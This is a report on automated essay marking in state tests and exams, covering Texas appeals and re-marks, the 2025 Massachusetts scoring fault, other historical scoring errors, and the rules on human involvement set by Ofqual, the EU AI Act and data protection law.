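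In one recent year no third-grader got full marks for the essay, according to *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, published by ATPE, a Texas educators' association. People mark about a quarter of the answers, and they gave no full marks either, so the question or the mark scheme may have been too demanding for that age. An engine that rarely gives high marks could also have contributed.

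### When a person gave the first mark

People had given the original mark for 42% of the scores that rose in 2026, and the engine for 58%. People mark only about a quarter of the answers, so their marks were about twice as likely to rise as the engine's.

The appeal results do not show that people mark worse than the engine, because Texas sends people the answers on which the engine has low confidence, and those are harder. Districts may also have appealed more of the answers first marked by people than of those first marked by the engine, or the reverse. Appeals against the engine's marks would have succeeded more often than appeals against people's marks only if people had first marked more than 42% of the answers that districts sent. That is possible, because since December 2025 people have also automatically re-marked the essays of students one mark short of the next performance level.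 Publishing the number of requests by first marker would show which appeals succeeded more often.

The agency took a similar view when Michelle Rinehart, superintendent of Alpine, a West Texas district of about 900 students, wrote to it in 2025. About 37% of the 79 tests Alpine had sent for re-marking had received higher marks. An official replied that marks of both kinds had changed on appeal, that the changes came from variability in judging writing, and that districts usually send only tests with a reasonable chance of rising. The calculation from the 2024 sample supports this reply for most grades but does not cover the third-grade results.

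In England, where people do all the marking, schools asked for reviews of 2.9% of exam papers and coursework components in summer 2025. The rate in Texas was lower, at 2% of tests, even after requests in Texas had tripled. English students have more at stake, but asking for a review is also riskier for them. On one paper in Ofqual's 2015 study, the real reviews had lowered 23% of the marks, although schools had presumably sent those scripts hoping for an increase. Second markers in Texas must also sometimes think a mark is too high, but the state's results cannot show how often.

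### A fairer comparison

Some Texas districts tried to use re-marks as evidence in a lawsuit against the state's education commissioner, which they lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a re-mark can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy, later told The Austin Chronicle that the re-marks were a cause for concern but not decisive evidence against the engine.

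Brister's point holds for a single essay. With many essays chosen at random, however, the direction of the changes shows whether the engine is harsher than people, even if nobody knows the right mark for any one of them. An authority could find out as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 essays at random from those that kept the engine's mark.
2. Draw 1,000 similar essays that people marked first. Texas could take these from its random check sample, leaving out any that the system also flagged. But for the draw, they would have kept the engine's mark.
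3. Mix the two sets and have people mark them all blind.
4. Count the marks that go down as well as those that go up, without taking marks away from any student.

The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how the possible causes would differ.

| Cause | Engine-marked essays: up / down | Human-marked essays: up / down |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disagreement only | 200 / 200 | 200 / 200 |
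| Engine too harsh | 280 / 130 | 200 / 200 |
| Engine erratic, but not harsh | 280 / 280 | 200 / 200 |
| New markers more generous than the first ones | 280 / 130 | 280 / 130 |

If 200 marks are expected to rise and 200 to fall, the difference between the two counts has a standard error of √(200 + 200), or 20, so a difference of 150 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Appeals in Texas show only how many marks rose, and the appealed essays were not chosen at random. If 280 marks rose, any of the last three causes in the table could explain it.

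### Arlington's late correction

Arlington, a school district between Dallas and Fort Worth, became a well-known case because dozens of its schools had their ratings raised in December 2025. The process had begun in June, when the district asked for 4,370 re-marks. Matt Smith, the superintendent, told CBS News that the district had a number of students "in a marginal range" whose work it wanted someone else to look at (*Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*).

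The re-marks raised the scores of 935 students, or 21%, according to Arlington ISD (2025). Two-thirds of these students (616) reached a higher performance level, and 39 met the criteria for graduation. The large share who moved up a level shows how carefully the district had chosen its cases, since a small rise would not usually change a typical student's level. Smith gave the school board early figures of 25% for grades 3 to 8 and 16% for the high school tests, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal*.

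In late July the agency told Arlington that a problem on the agency's side would keep the new marks out of the August ratings. The district appealed, and on 9 December the agency confirmed that several schools had received inaccurate ratings. Arlington ISD (2025) announced that six schools had gained at least one letter grade, including an elementary school that went from F to D. Another 38 schools improved by less than a letter grade, and the district's overall score rose from 76 to 77 out of 100.

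In December, the agency corrected its failure to count marks that people had already changed. The figure of 38 schools is sometimes cited as a sign of bad automated marking, but the case is better evidence of how slow corrections can be, since ratings that the state knew were out of date stood for almost four months.

Published figures for the cost also differ because the district paid the $50 fee only for re-marks that did not raise the score. All 4,370 re-marks could have cost $218,500, which fits an early report of more than $200,000. Without the 935 that rose, the other 3,435 come to $171,750, which fits the later figure of more than $170,000. Arlington's total works out to about $184 per raised score.

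### The changes of September 2026

Texas raised far more scores in September 2026 than appeals had raised that year, but the agency said the engine had marked none of the answers involved. The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students gained marks on very short reading answers, and that their exams made up about 1.7% of the more than 1.6 million under review. The students were in grades 6 to 8 and English I.

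The change came from a yearly review in which content experts look for answers that deserve credit but do not fit the original marking rules. Jake Kobersky, an agency spokesman, gave the example of a student who types "ferst" when the answer is "first". As with appeals, no student could lose marks. Nine schools and five districts moved up a letter grade, and one middle school in Galveston gained six points.

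This episode is no evidence for or against the essay marking, but it shows another way to correct marks. When experts decide to accept a spelling, the state can give the mark to every student who wrote it, whether or not anyone complained. Districts did not have to ask for a correction, pay for one or appeal against their ratings. Essay marks are harder to correct this way, because no two essays are the same and finding one misjudged essay does not show which others the marker misjudged.

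### Who can afford to ask

At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, the district sent 59 tests for rescoring, and 22 scores rose. Seven students went from failing their English test to passing it. One could stay in a basketball class instead of taking a remedial course, and another could take an additional advanced course. At $50 each, the fee for the 37 tests whose scores did not rise would have been $1,850. Most parents at the school have low incomes, and the principal, Ben Jones, told The Dallas Morning News, in an article the News-Journal republished, that they were unlikely to risk $50 on a rescore themselves.

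A student's chance of a re-mark depends largely on the district. More than 250 of about 1,200 districts and charter networks asked for re-marks in 2026. Some of the others may have lacked the money or staff to read thousands of essays, while North East Independent School District looked at its results and decided that requests would not help. The roughly 51,000 requests that failed that year would cost districts about $2.6 million at the standard fee.

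The rule against lowering marks protects students from being punished for appealing, but it can distort school ratings. Ordinary marking errors mostly cancel out in a school's average, because some marks are too high and others too low. A district that appeals gets some of the low errors corrected and keeps all the high ones, so its ratings rise relative to those of a district with equally good students that did not appeal. Rinehart complained that the ratings treat the scores as definitive and make no allowance for error. Appeals reduce that problem for individual students but may make comparisons between schools less fair.

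Automatic re-marking spreads the benefit more evenly because nobody has to request it. A Senate amendment to House Bill 8 in the Texas Legislature specified that it should be free for districts, as it already is. But it helps only students who are one mark short. At least one district has responded by requesting re-marks for students who are two marks short, so money still matters for students slightly further from the boundary. Another bill put to the Texas Legislature in 2025 would have entitled parents to a free human re-mark if their child failed a test on which a machine had marked the written answer. That would have removed the cost for the families with most to lose, though they would still have had to know about it and apply in writing.

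Timing also limits the value of a successful appeal. New marks arrive weeks after the school year ends. By then, some students have already been told they failed, and schools have begun planning their remedial classes. Jones had bought medals for students who met their goals and later learned that other students had earned medals too.

### Could England run appeals against an engine?

Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator, thinks appeals would be one of the main difficulties if AI alone marked English exams. In January, he told the House of Commons Education Committee hearing *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026) that students should be able to ask why they received a mark and have a different human being look at their work. Algorithms inside a "black box" make it hard to explain a mark. He also asked what would follow for other candidates marked by the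 same algorithms if a person found that the AI had wrongly withheld a mark: "Are they all wrong, even if they have not asked for a review?"

Texas has shown that administering human re-marks is manageable. People there re-marked more than 64,000 tests in one season, and a human mark replaces the engine's if it is higher. The second marker can also give reasons for the new mark, even if nobody can explain the first.

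Bauckham's question about the other candidates is harder. The Texas procedure doesn't answer it, because a successful appeal changes only one student's result. English boards already face a smaller version of the problem when an examiner turns out to be unreliable, but they can re-mark that examiner's other scripts. An engine may have marked every script in the country, which is far too many to re-mark after each successful appeal.

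It would also be unnecessary in most cases. If the second marker takes a slightly different view of an essay, the change is little evidence about anyone else's mark, but a cluster of large changes may mean that other marks are wrong too. After the third-grade appeals of 2025, a blind re-mark of a few hundred other third-grade essays, chosen at random and including the automatic zeros, would have shown whether the problem extended to children whose districts had not asked for a re-mark.

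## Known scoring failures and who noticed them

Massachusetts corrected about 1,400 essay scores in the summer of 2025 after a teacher noticed marks that did not fit the essays. The state accepted that the marks were wrong and blamed a technical fault. This makes the case better evidence of how automated marking can fail than the raised marks in Texas, most of which could reflect ordinary disagreement.

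### How Massachusetts came to rely on an engine

Students in Massachusetts take the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS) tests in grades 3 to 8 and in grade 10. By spring 2025 they no longer had to pass the tests to graduate, but the state still used the results to judge schools and districts. An essay is worth up to seven marks in grades 3 to 5 and eight in the older grades, divided between ideas and conventions such as grammar.

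Massachusetts introduced automated marking slowly. A memo to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) describes two trials. In the first, an engine re-marked one essay question from the 2017 tests. In the second, it re-marked nearly 400,000 answers to one essay question from each of grades 3 to 8 in 2018 and one short-answer question. Neither trial affected a student's result.

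By 2023 an engine from the testing company Pearson was acting as a second marker, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *2023 Next-Generation MCAS and MCAS-Alt Technical Report* (2024). People gave the first mark, and the engine then marked a tenth of the answers to ten essay questions. If the two marks differed by more than one point, a senior marker decided. Otherwise the first mark stood. A fault in the engine could waste a senior marker's time but could not by itself change a student's mark.

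By 2025 the engine and human markers had swapped roles in grades 3 to 8. According to the department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, the engine gives the first mark in these grades, and people give a "read-behind" mark on 10% of answers. In grade 10, a person and an engine both mark every essay.

The most detailed account of the 2025 marking comes from Rhode Island, which uses the MCAS tests and has the same main contractor, Cognia. The Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026) describes that year's change to new online platforms and a new marking company, Measurement Incorporated, which marked both states' answers in a single pool. The company also supplies human markers to New Jersey. Its marking engine, Project Essay Grade, takes about 850 measurements of each essay, from word count to the smoothness of transitions.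 Developers build about 100 statistical models for each criterion and combine the best ones.

The engine passed its tests before marking began. On the grade 3 essay question, its QWK with human markers was 0.82 for ideas and 0.81 for conventions, close to the agreement between two people. The lowest QWK for any question was 0.79, above the required minimum of 0.65. But such tests use a few hundred answers from earlier trials and cannot reveal a fault that begins during live marking.

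### A zero in Lowell

Massachusetts sends schools early results so that they can plan their teaching. Two state officials told schools in June that the release would include about half of the essays from grades 3 to 8 and all high school essays (Cullen and Kelley, 2025, *Using MCAS Early Release Data*). Teachers could therefore compare these essays with their marks.

In mid-July, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell told the principal and district leaders that something looked wrong with the scoring of MCAS essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, described three of the essays in Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. Two seemed to be off by one and two marks, which could be ordinary disagreement. The third scored zero out of seven, but Crocker-Roberge gave it six.

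After the state learned of the problem, Cognia investigated and had the affected essays re-marked. The state said that the spread of marks in randomly chosen batches was also rechecked. It said that a "temporary technical issue" had affected roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%, and had ended by early August.

A technical fault can be easier to correct than a misjudged essay, because a contractor that identifies the cause can search for every essay with the same fault, including those of students whose teachers noticed nothing. One report from Lowell, for example, led to corrections in 145 districts.

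The state's description of the cause is vague enough to fit a damaged file, a failed connection or a faulty update. ClassCloud, an AI company that writes a newsletter for school leaders, reports that Crocker-Roberge reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the engine had taken off marks without good reason, for example when students quoted the passage without quotation marks. That would be a different kind of problem, a weakness in how the engine scored writing, and it might affect far more than 1,400 essays. But the newsletter is a second-hand account that the company polishes with AI, so this claim needs better evidence.

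The correction came in time partly because the teacher read the essays early. Boston.com places the report within the state's discrepancy period, when schools can point out errors. The department's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) lists that period as 6 to 11 August, about three weeks later, and says the state will not accept or review reports after it ends. The state might well have made an exception for a contractor's fault, but a teacher who first read the essays in September would have had no routine way to report it.

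In its guidance, the state also did not direct teachers to look for wrong marks. The discrepancies Cullen and Kelley listed were errors in records, such as missing tests, incorrect identification numbers and absences.

### One or two students per district?

The published figures for the Massachusetts fault are inconsistent. According to Boston.com, the fault affected an average of one or two students in each of the 145 districts, or 145 to 290 students in all. But the published count of 1,400 affected essays works out to nearly ten per district. No grade's test has more than two essays, so the fault must have affected at least 700 students, or about five per district.

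The state may have been describing a typical district rather than calculating an average. If 100 of the districts had 150 faulty essays between them, the other 45 would have had 1,250, or about 28 each. That could have happened if the fault affected whole batches from larger districts. Somebody may also have confused districts with schools. A count for each district would resolve the discrepancy. It is also unclear whether any of the 1,400 essays came from Rhode Island.

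### Why the routine checks missed it

The state says that people check 10% of the engine's marks. A random 10% sample would have included about 140 of the faulty essays, but these could still go unnoticed in statewide totals if nobody investigated each large discrepancy.

The Rhode Island Department of Education describes a different 10%, the essays on which the engine had the least confidence. It says that expert markers' marks replaced the engine's on these essays, while the engine's mark stood for the other 90%. In a footnote, it adds that this design produced no pairs of human and machine marks, and that no essay received two human marks, so nobody could calculate an agreement rate.

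If Massachusetts used the same design, an essay wrongly given a zero with high confidence would have stayed among the 90% that no person marked. No comparison of marks would have revealed the error, which would explain the failure. According to the Rhode Island report, the two states' procedures were identical except where it notes otherwise. But the Massachusetts spokesperson told Boston.com that people mark the 10% to compare marks and find discrepancies. This conflict matters more than the percentage, and both descriptions can be right only if people also marked a separate sample.

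In the system Rhode Island describes, Measurement Incorporated checked people more closely than the engine. On each maths question, two people independently marked a random tenth of the answers, which came to more than 7,000. As in England, human markers also received answers with known marks, without being told which ones they were. The essays that the engine marked were not marked a second time in this way.

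The system automatically sent an essay to a person if the text was too long, contained unexpected characters, took too long to process or caused a system error. But if it found no text, it labelled the answer blank without human review.

That exception suggests one way a good essay could get no marks. If a fault lost the text between the student's computer and the engine, the system would have treated the essay as blank. This is only a guess, and the Lowell essay's zero counts against it, because the early results were supposed to show a missing answer as an empty space. Still, a person who looked at a small sample of the "blank" essays could quickly find such a fault.

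Cognia's later checks were unlikely to catch wrong marks. Two analysts separately programmed each table of results and compared their work, and other staff checked the reports for a sample of schools. These checks can confirm that a report contains the mark the marking system supplied, but not that the essay deserved it.

### What changed afterwards

When the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education updated its published description of the marking on 26 September 2025, after the correction, it still gave 10% as the share that people check in grades 3 to 8. The contractors may have added technical checks that this general description would not cover.

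Crocker-Roberge told Boston.com that having people mark only 10% may not yet be enough for high-stakes results. Whether a larger share would have helped depends on which essays it included. Doubling the low-confidence group to 20% would still have missed a wrong zero that the engine gave with high confidence. A much smaller random sample could have revealed the fault if someone had investigated every large discrepancy.

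The state already has a stronger design in grade 10. If the same fault had occurred there, every answer wrongly given a zero would also have had a human mark. Extending that design to the younger grades would require about 750,000 human readings instead of 75,000, which would remove most of the saving from automated marking.

### The rise in zeros in Texas

Texas first used its engine for official results in December 2023, and many more students than before got zero for their written answers. Districts suspected the engine was the cause. According to Bot Mutiny, officials at the Texas Education Agency pointed to other causes, including the large number of students retaking the test.

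The engine was an obvious possible cause because it was new, but other things had changed too. What had changed depends on which earlier round is used for comparison.

| December 2023 compared with | Test format | Marking | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | New | Engine instead of people | Probably similar |
| Spring 2023 | The same | Engine instead of people | Many more retaking the test |

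Neither comparison isolates the effect of the scoring engine. The redesigned test required far more writing, so students may have earned more zeros in December 2023 than a year earlier regardless of who marked their work. The spring 2023 test had the new format, but most students were probably taking it for the first time.

A change in the mix of candidates can greatly change the share of essays that get zero. Suppose human markers would give zero to 20% of essays by first-time candidates and 60% of those by students retaking the test. If retakers make up 10% of candidates in spring, 24% of all essays get zero. If they make up 80% in December, 52% do, even though the marking is equally strict. These numbers are invented, but the agency's explanation is plausible because a shift in candidates could have this effect.

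The agency could easily test this explanation by comparing the share of zeros among students who retook the test in spring 2023, when people marked every answer, with the share among those who retook it in December. If the two shares were about the same, the mix of candidates would explain most of the rise. If the December share was much higher, the engine or harder questions might be the cause. Having people blind-mark a random sample of the December zeros would then help to separate those two causes.

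In the Texas Education Agency's figures for the next round, in spring 2024, the engine gave no more zeros for ideas than people did, excluding automatic zeros. This makes it less likely that the engine generally gave too many zeros. It does not show that the December zeros were correct, because the spring candidates were different and Cambium had retrained the engine since December.

The retakers probably account for at least part of the rise. It is still unclear whether the engine added to it, so this report treats the episode as disputed rather than as a confirmed failure.

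### Errors without an essay engine

Large scoring errors long predate the automated marking of essays. In 2000 a contractor in Minnesota used the wrong answer key for a maths test that students had to pass to graduate, and wrongly failed 7,930 of them. The error was found because a father asked to see his daughter's test. The questions were multiple-choice, so marking them required no judgement, and anyone with the paper and the key could prove the mistake.

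A scanning problem affected the October 2005 round of the SAT, the American university admissions test. Klein (2006), in *Processing Glitch on SAT Forces Rescoring of Some Tests*, reported that about 4,000 students, nearly 1% of those who took it, got scores that were too low because the system had counted some correct answers as wrong. Two students prompted the discovery by asking for their answers to be checked by hand. The College Board, which runs the SAT, announced the problem in March 2006 and sent colleges a list of affected applicants. Many colleges were due to announce their decisions a few weeks later.

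The share of candidates affected by the SAT error was about five times the share of essays affected in Massachusetts. As Klein noted, The Washington Post had reported that some students may have received higher scores than they earned. Complaints tend to miss such errors because these students have little reason to ask for a check.

Human marking of written answers can also go wrong on a large scale. In Connecticut, a new contractor's markers gave written answers much lower scores than in a trial the year before, according to Education Week (2004). The same company had marked the trial. Officials at the state education department noticed the problem by comparing the two sets of results. That method can find a general shift in standards, but 1,400 wrong marks among 750,000 would hardly move a statewide average.

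Errors can also enter after marking, when a company converts marks into reported scores. In one such case, described in a report on testing errors that Education Week (2003) covered, roughly 250,000 students in six states received incorrect scores. Answer keys, scanners and score conversions can fail whether people or an engine marks the essays, so moving to an engine replaces some risks but leaves these in place.

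### Who noticed each failure

The table includes two Texas episodes from the previous section, the appeals over third-grade essays and the correction of very short answers.

| What went wrong | How many were affected | Who noticed | How long it took | What was corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, 2000: wrong answer key | 7,930 students wrongly failed | A parent | Several months | The students' results |
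| SAT, October 2005: scanning error | About 4,000 students with low scores | Two students | Five months to the public announcement | Scores, with a notice to colleges |
| Texas, December 2023: more zeros, cause disputed | No agreed figure | School districts | Unresolved | The agency did not accept that there was a fault |
| Massachusetts, 2025: technical fault | About 1,400 essays | A teacher | About three weeks from the teacher's report | The affected essays |
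| Texas, 2025: low third-grade marks, unexplained | About 380 raised scores in Dallas alone | School districts | Unresolved | Only the tests that districts appealed |
| Texas, 2026: correct short answers refused | About 27,200 students | The state's content experts | From spring to September | Every affected student's marks |

In the three confirmed failures of 2000, 2005 and 2025, a student, a parent or a teacher noticed the problem. They had a reason to expect a better mark for a particular student, which the statistics could not provide. They also needed access to the work or a right to have it checked. The Texas experts in 2026 found the problem in their yearly review, without acting for a student or responding to a complaint.

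This record omits failures that nobody noticed, so it cannot show how often automated marking fails. It probably overrepresents large faults. In Massachusetts, schools could read about half of the essays in the affected grades, so perhaps 700 of the 1,400 faulty ones were visible to a teacher. Suppose that each visible faulty essay had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a report that the state acted on. The chance of at least one such report would be 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. For a fault a tenth of the size, with 70 visible essays, it would be about 7%, so about 14 faults of that size would go unnoticed for every one found. The true chance of a report is unknown, but a smaller fault would be harder to find in any case.

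Faults that lower marks are also more likely to be recorded than faults that raise them. If an engine wrongly gave 1,400 weak essays six out of seven, a few teachers might be puzzled, but hardly anyone would appeal. The error could still harm other candidates competing for the same places.

The number of known failures also depends on how far exam authorities let others check their marking. An authority that allowed no checks could have worse marking than others and still have no known failures. Massachusetts lets teachers read essays beside their marks, and Texas lets districts ask for re-marks and publishes its agreement rates. The report that Education Week covered described the testing industry as "shrouded in secrecy", although an executive at the publisher Houghton Mifflin replied that everything in the industry was very visible.

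## Who must decide the mark and answer for it

Massachusetts could have an engine alone mark most essays in grades 3 to 8 because no US federal law requires a person to mark them. England has a rule that requires human marking. The European Union regulates marking engines but doesn't require anyone to read each answer. A candidate whose essay nobody read could therefore have a strong complaint in one country and none in another.

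### England's rule

Exam boards and other awarding organisations in England must follow Ofqual's General Conditions of Recognition, which leave marking to "Assessors". *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* (2023), a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, quotes the definition: "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking." An AI marking engine is not a person, so it cannot be an assessor. The rule also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves. Since the definition includes reviewing, an engine presumably could not decide an appeal on its own either.

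In a policy paper, Ofqual (2024) explains that it wrote to all awarding organisations in September 2023 to confirm that its rules do not allow AI to mark alone. The roughly 240 organisations issue about 11 million certificates a year. Ofqual cited the need for human judgement and, as a precaution, the risk that bias, errors and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair. Better engines might remove that risk, but even one that made no mistakes would not meet the requirement for human judgement, so Ofqual would have to change its rules before an engine could mark alone.

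Ofqual does not count marking software as AI if human experts set the marking rules and the software cannot go beyond them, so a board may use a program that accepts "oxygen" and an agreed list of misspellings. A regression engine is harder to classify because its weights come from examiners' marks rather than from experts' rules, but stay fixed while it marks.

The rules in Wales are similar. Qualifications Wales' *Our updated position statement on artificial intelligence* warns that using AI as an assessor is likely to breach the regulator's conditions.

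### How much human involvement is enough?

In Ofqual's working paper on AI in marking, published on 14 January 2026, Williamson identifies a problem with proving that an engine follows the rules. Condition H5.2 concerns whether a mark takes account of all the admissible evidence in a candidate's work. A board can feed a whole essay into a neural network, but it cannot easily show that the network based the mark on all of it rather than, for example, only the first half.

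Williamson also points out that even a poor human marker can understand the sentences in an answer. For this reason, Bennett and Zhang, assessment researchers she cites, recommended in 2015 that exam organisations keep trained human markers in the process unless a broad range of evidence justified using an engine alone.

The paper does not say how much human involvement would be enough, and calls this a key question for regulators. In some places it says that using AI as the "sole" marker breaks the rules, and in others it says "sole or primary". Under the first wording, a board that copied New Zealand's system, in which people marked about 30% of scripts in May 2026, might argue that it complied because the engine was not the exam's sole marker. However, Ofqual objects to AI as the sole means of determining a student's mark, which the engine would be for the other 70% of scripts.

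Having a person approve every mark might not be enough either. Williamson cites the legal scholar Tjong Tjin Tai, who argues that AI is still the decision-maker if a person automatically approves its decisions, for example because an employer has told them to. A board would have to show that its reviewers actually considered the answers.

Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), a summary of the paper, says AI is promising for checking human marking and training new markers but "nowhere near ready" for high-stakes marking. Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, adds that people would not trust even a technically perfect system if they did not know who was responsible when something went wrong.

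At present, the exam board clearly answers to Ofqual for the mark, and would still do so if it bought its marking engine from another company. Bauckham told the House of Commons Education Committee that Ofqual had used its enforcement powers 26 times in 2025. Ofqual can fine a board, impose legally binding conditions on it or, as a last resort, withdraw its recognition.

Ofqual updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026 to give more prominence to efficiency, innovation and growth, but the rule has not changed. *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, quotes Ofqual's statement that its regulatory approach "remains the same". In *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, Dyson (2026) previewed a speech in which Bauckham planned to say that AI was "not actually as good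 as you might think" at marking. Bauckham also wanted laws and regulations to make clear what AI may and may not do.

### Are human markers any easier to understand?

Supporters of automated marking reply that human judgement has its own faults. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that markers tire and their standards drift. The association, a professional body for digital assessment, sees human oversight as part of using AI responsibly rather than a reason to avoid it. It mentions a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks on more than 91% of answers and passed the less certain ones to people. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many marks each question carried or how often two human markers would have agreed.

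A deeper version of this argument is about transparency. In a 2019 paper that Williamson discusses, Zerilli and colleagues accept that neural networks are opaque but deny that they are much more opaque than people. Psychologists have long known that people cannot fully or faithfully describe how they reach decisions. An examiner's reasons for a mark may be rationalisations of a first impression. On this view, regulators who demand a full explanation of an engine's marks set a standard that no examiner meets.

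The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure objects that this compares a single mind with a single machine, whereas people make important decisions within institutions. A judge may be biased, but courts have procedures meant to limit the effect of any one judge's failings. Williamson sees a parallel in marking, where boards train examiners, standardise and monitor their marking, and allow appeals.

Another critic, Adams, questions whether a decision-maker has to be able to explain itself, since an explanation that other people discover may be just as good. Human decisions are easier for others to explain because people share social norms. If an examiner is too generous to essays with elegant handwriting, for instance, a colleague can guess the cause and check for it. An engine's errors may follow no pattern that a person would think of.

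Maclure's reply explains why people can reasonably trust examiners whose thinking they cannot see. It does not rule out similar trust in an engine, because an authority can put checks on an engine too. Texas monitors its engine daily and lets districts ask for a human re-mark. In one respect an engine is easier to investigate than a person, since staff can change one word of an essay and have the engine mark it again as often as they like, while an examiner would remember the essay.

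Engines still differ from human examiners in two ways. One faulty engine can affect every candidate in the country, and an engine cannot discuss an unexpected answer with a senior examiner as a colleague can. These are good reasons to check engines more strictly than individual examiners, but weaker reasons to ban them permanently.

As a compromise, Ferrara and Qunbar, also cited by Williamson, would accept an engine's marks as valid if a significant portion of the features it uses were explainable and relevant, and if the marks were at least as accurate as human ones. This standard would be achievable, but assessment experts have not yet agreed on what "significant" and "explainable" should mean.

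### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including engines that mark exams. Like Ofqual's policy, the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It generally covers engines that learn to mark from examples.

The Act exempts some systems that support human work without replacing it. An engine that looks for unusual patterns in examiners' marking might qualify, so the Act, like Ofqual, treats checking examiners more leniently than marking candidates. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, and lawyers could disagree about whether assessing a candidate's ability counts as profiling.

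The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If an exam authority buys an engine from a company, the company is the provider and the authority is the deployer. An authority that builds its own engine is both. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer must give that job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people must be able to:

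- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- disregard or reverse its output
- stop it.

The Act does not say that a person must check each mark. By contrast, for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it normally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Sampled review of exam marks might therefore be lawful, provided that the people in charge could detect a serious fault and stop the engine in time. A sample containing only answers that the engine marked with low confidence would be hard to defend, since it would miss errors the engine made with high confidence.

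The duties for high-risk systems such as marking engines were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027. No exam authority has yet had to show that its sampling meets the standard, and no court has ruled on the question.

The Act can also apply to organisations outside the EU if their systems' output is used in the EU. An English exam board that used an engine to mark exams for schools in Spain might have to comply, even though Ofqual regulates its exams in England.

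### Data protection law

Data protection law gives candidates rights. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. It held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. An exam result that decides whether a student graduates or gets a university place would probably qualify as significant. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. There must also be safeguards, which usually include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision.

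An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human review. According to guidelines from European data protection regulators, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant information. A reviewer who confirms marks without reading the essays would not meet that standard.

In 2023 the Court of Justice interpreted the article more broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency whose credit scores banks used to decide whether to lend. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an engine's mark could count as a decision even if an official later issues the certificate.

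The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but relaxed this part of it in February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make significant decisions by automated means even when none of the three exceptions applies. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive information, such as health or religion, which candidates sometimes write about in essays.

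Under the new UK law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The law sets no minimum reading time or percentage of cases, though ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

England came close to testing these rules in 2020, when the pandemic led the government to cancel exams. Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust the grades teachers had submitted. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, noted Ofqual's position that this was not automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. The government dropped the adjusted grades within days, before a court could rule on that position. Bauckham told the House of Commons Education Committee that the 2020 arrangements had separated grades too much from students' actual performance, whereas an engine that marks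 essays does assess the candidate's own work.

The Information Commissioner's Office has used a machine-marked multiple-choice exam as an example of automated decision-making under data protection law, although Ofqual does not regard that kind of marking as AI. A candidate can therefore have data protection rights over a mark that complies with Ofqual's rules.

### Did a person decide an unsampled mark?

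Suppose an engine gives a candidate's essay 11 out of 20 with high confidence. The random draw does not select the essay, no other rule sends it to a person, and the candidate misses a grade by one mark.

The authority could name many people who contributed to that 11. Some wrote the mark scheme or marked the training answers, and others set the confidence threshold, reviewed the daily statistics and approved the results. But they all made decisions about the system, and none of them considered this essay. On the most natural reading of data protection law, nobody was meaningfully involved in deciding the mark, whether people checked 10% or 90% of the other candidates' essays. If the authority used the engine's confidence to choose which answers people would read, the engine's output helped determine that nobody would read this one.

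A better argument for the authority is that the relevant decision is the final grade, not the mark for one essay. If the essay carries 20 of the exam's 200 marks and examiners awarded the other 180, people clearly took part in deciding the grade. The SCHUFA ruling weakens this argument when the engine's mark makes the difference between two grades, as it does here. The authority cannot use it if machines mark the whole test. In a Texas reading test, for example, software also marks the multiple-choice questions, so a student may get a result without anyone judging any of the answers.

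The original mark is still an automated decision even if the candidate has a right to a human re-mark. The law requires a chance of human intervention because no human was involved when the mark was first decided.

### Academic judgement at universities

A related argument arose in October 2026 about universities in England and Wales. The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews students' complaints, from considering matters of academic judgement. If a student argues that an essay deserved 65 instead of 58, the university can reply that this is for academics to decide.

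In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Jim Dickinson warns that universities could weaken this protection by using AI to mark. He notes that the adjudicator defines academic judgement as a matter on which an academic expert's opinion is essential. The adjudicator can still examine the facts of a case and the fairness of the process. Who or what decided a mark is a question of fact, so a student could complain that no expert had formed an opinion.

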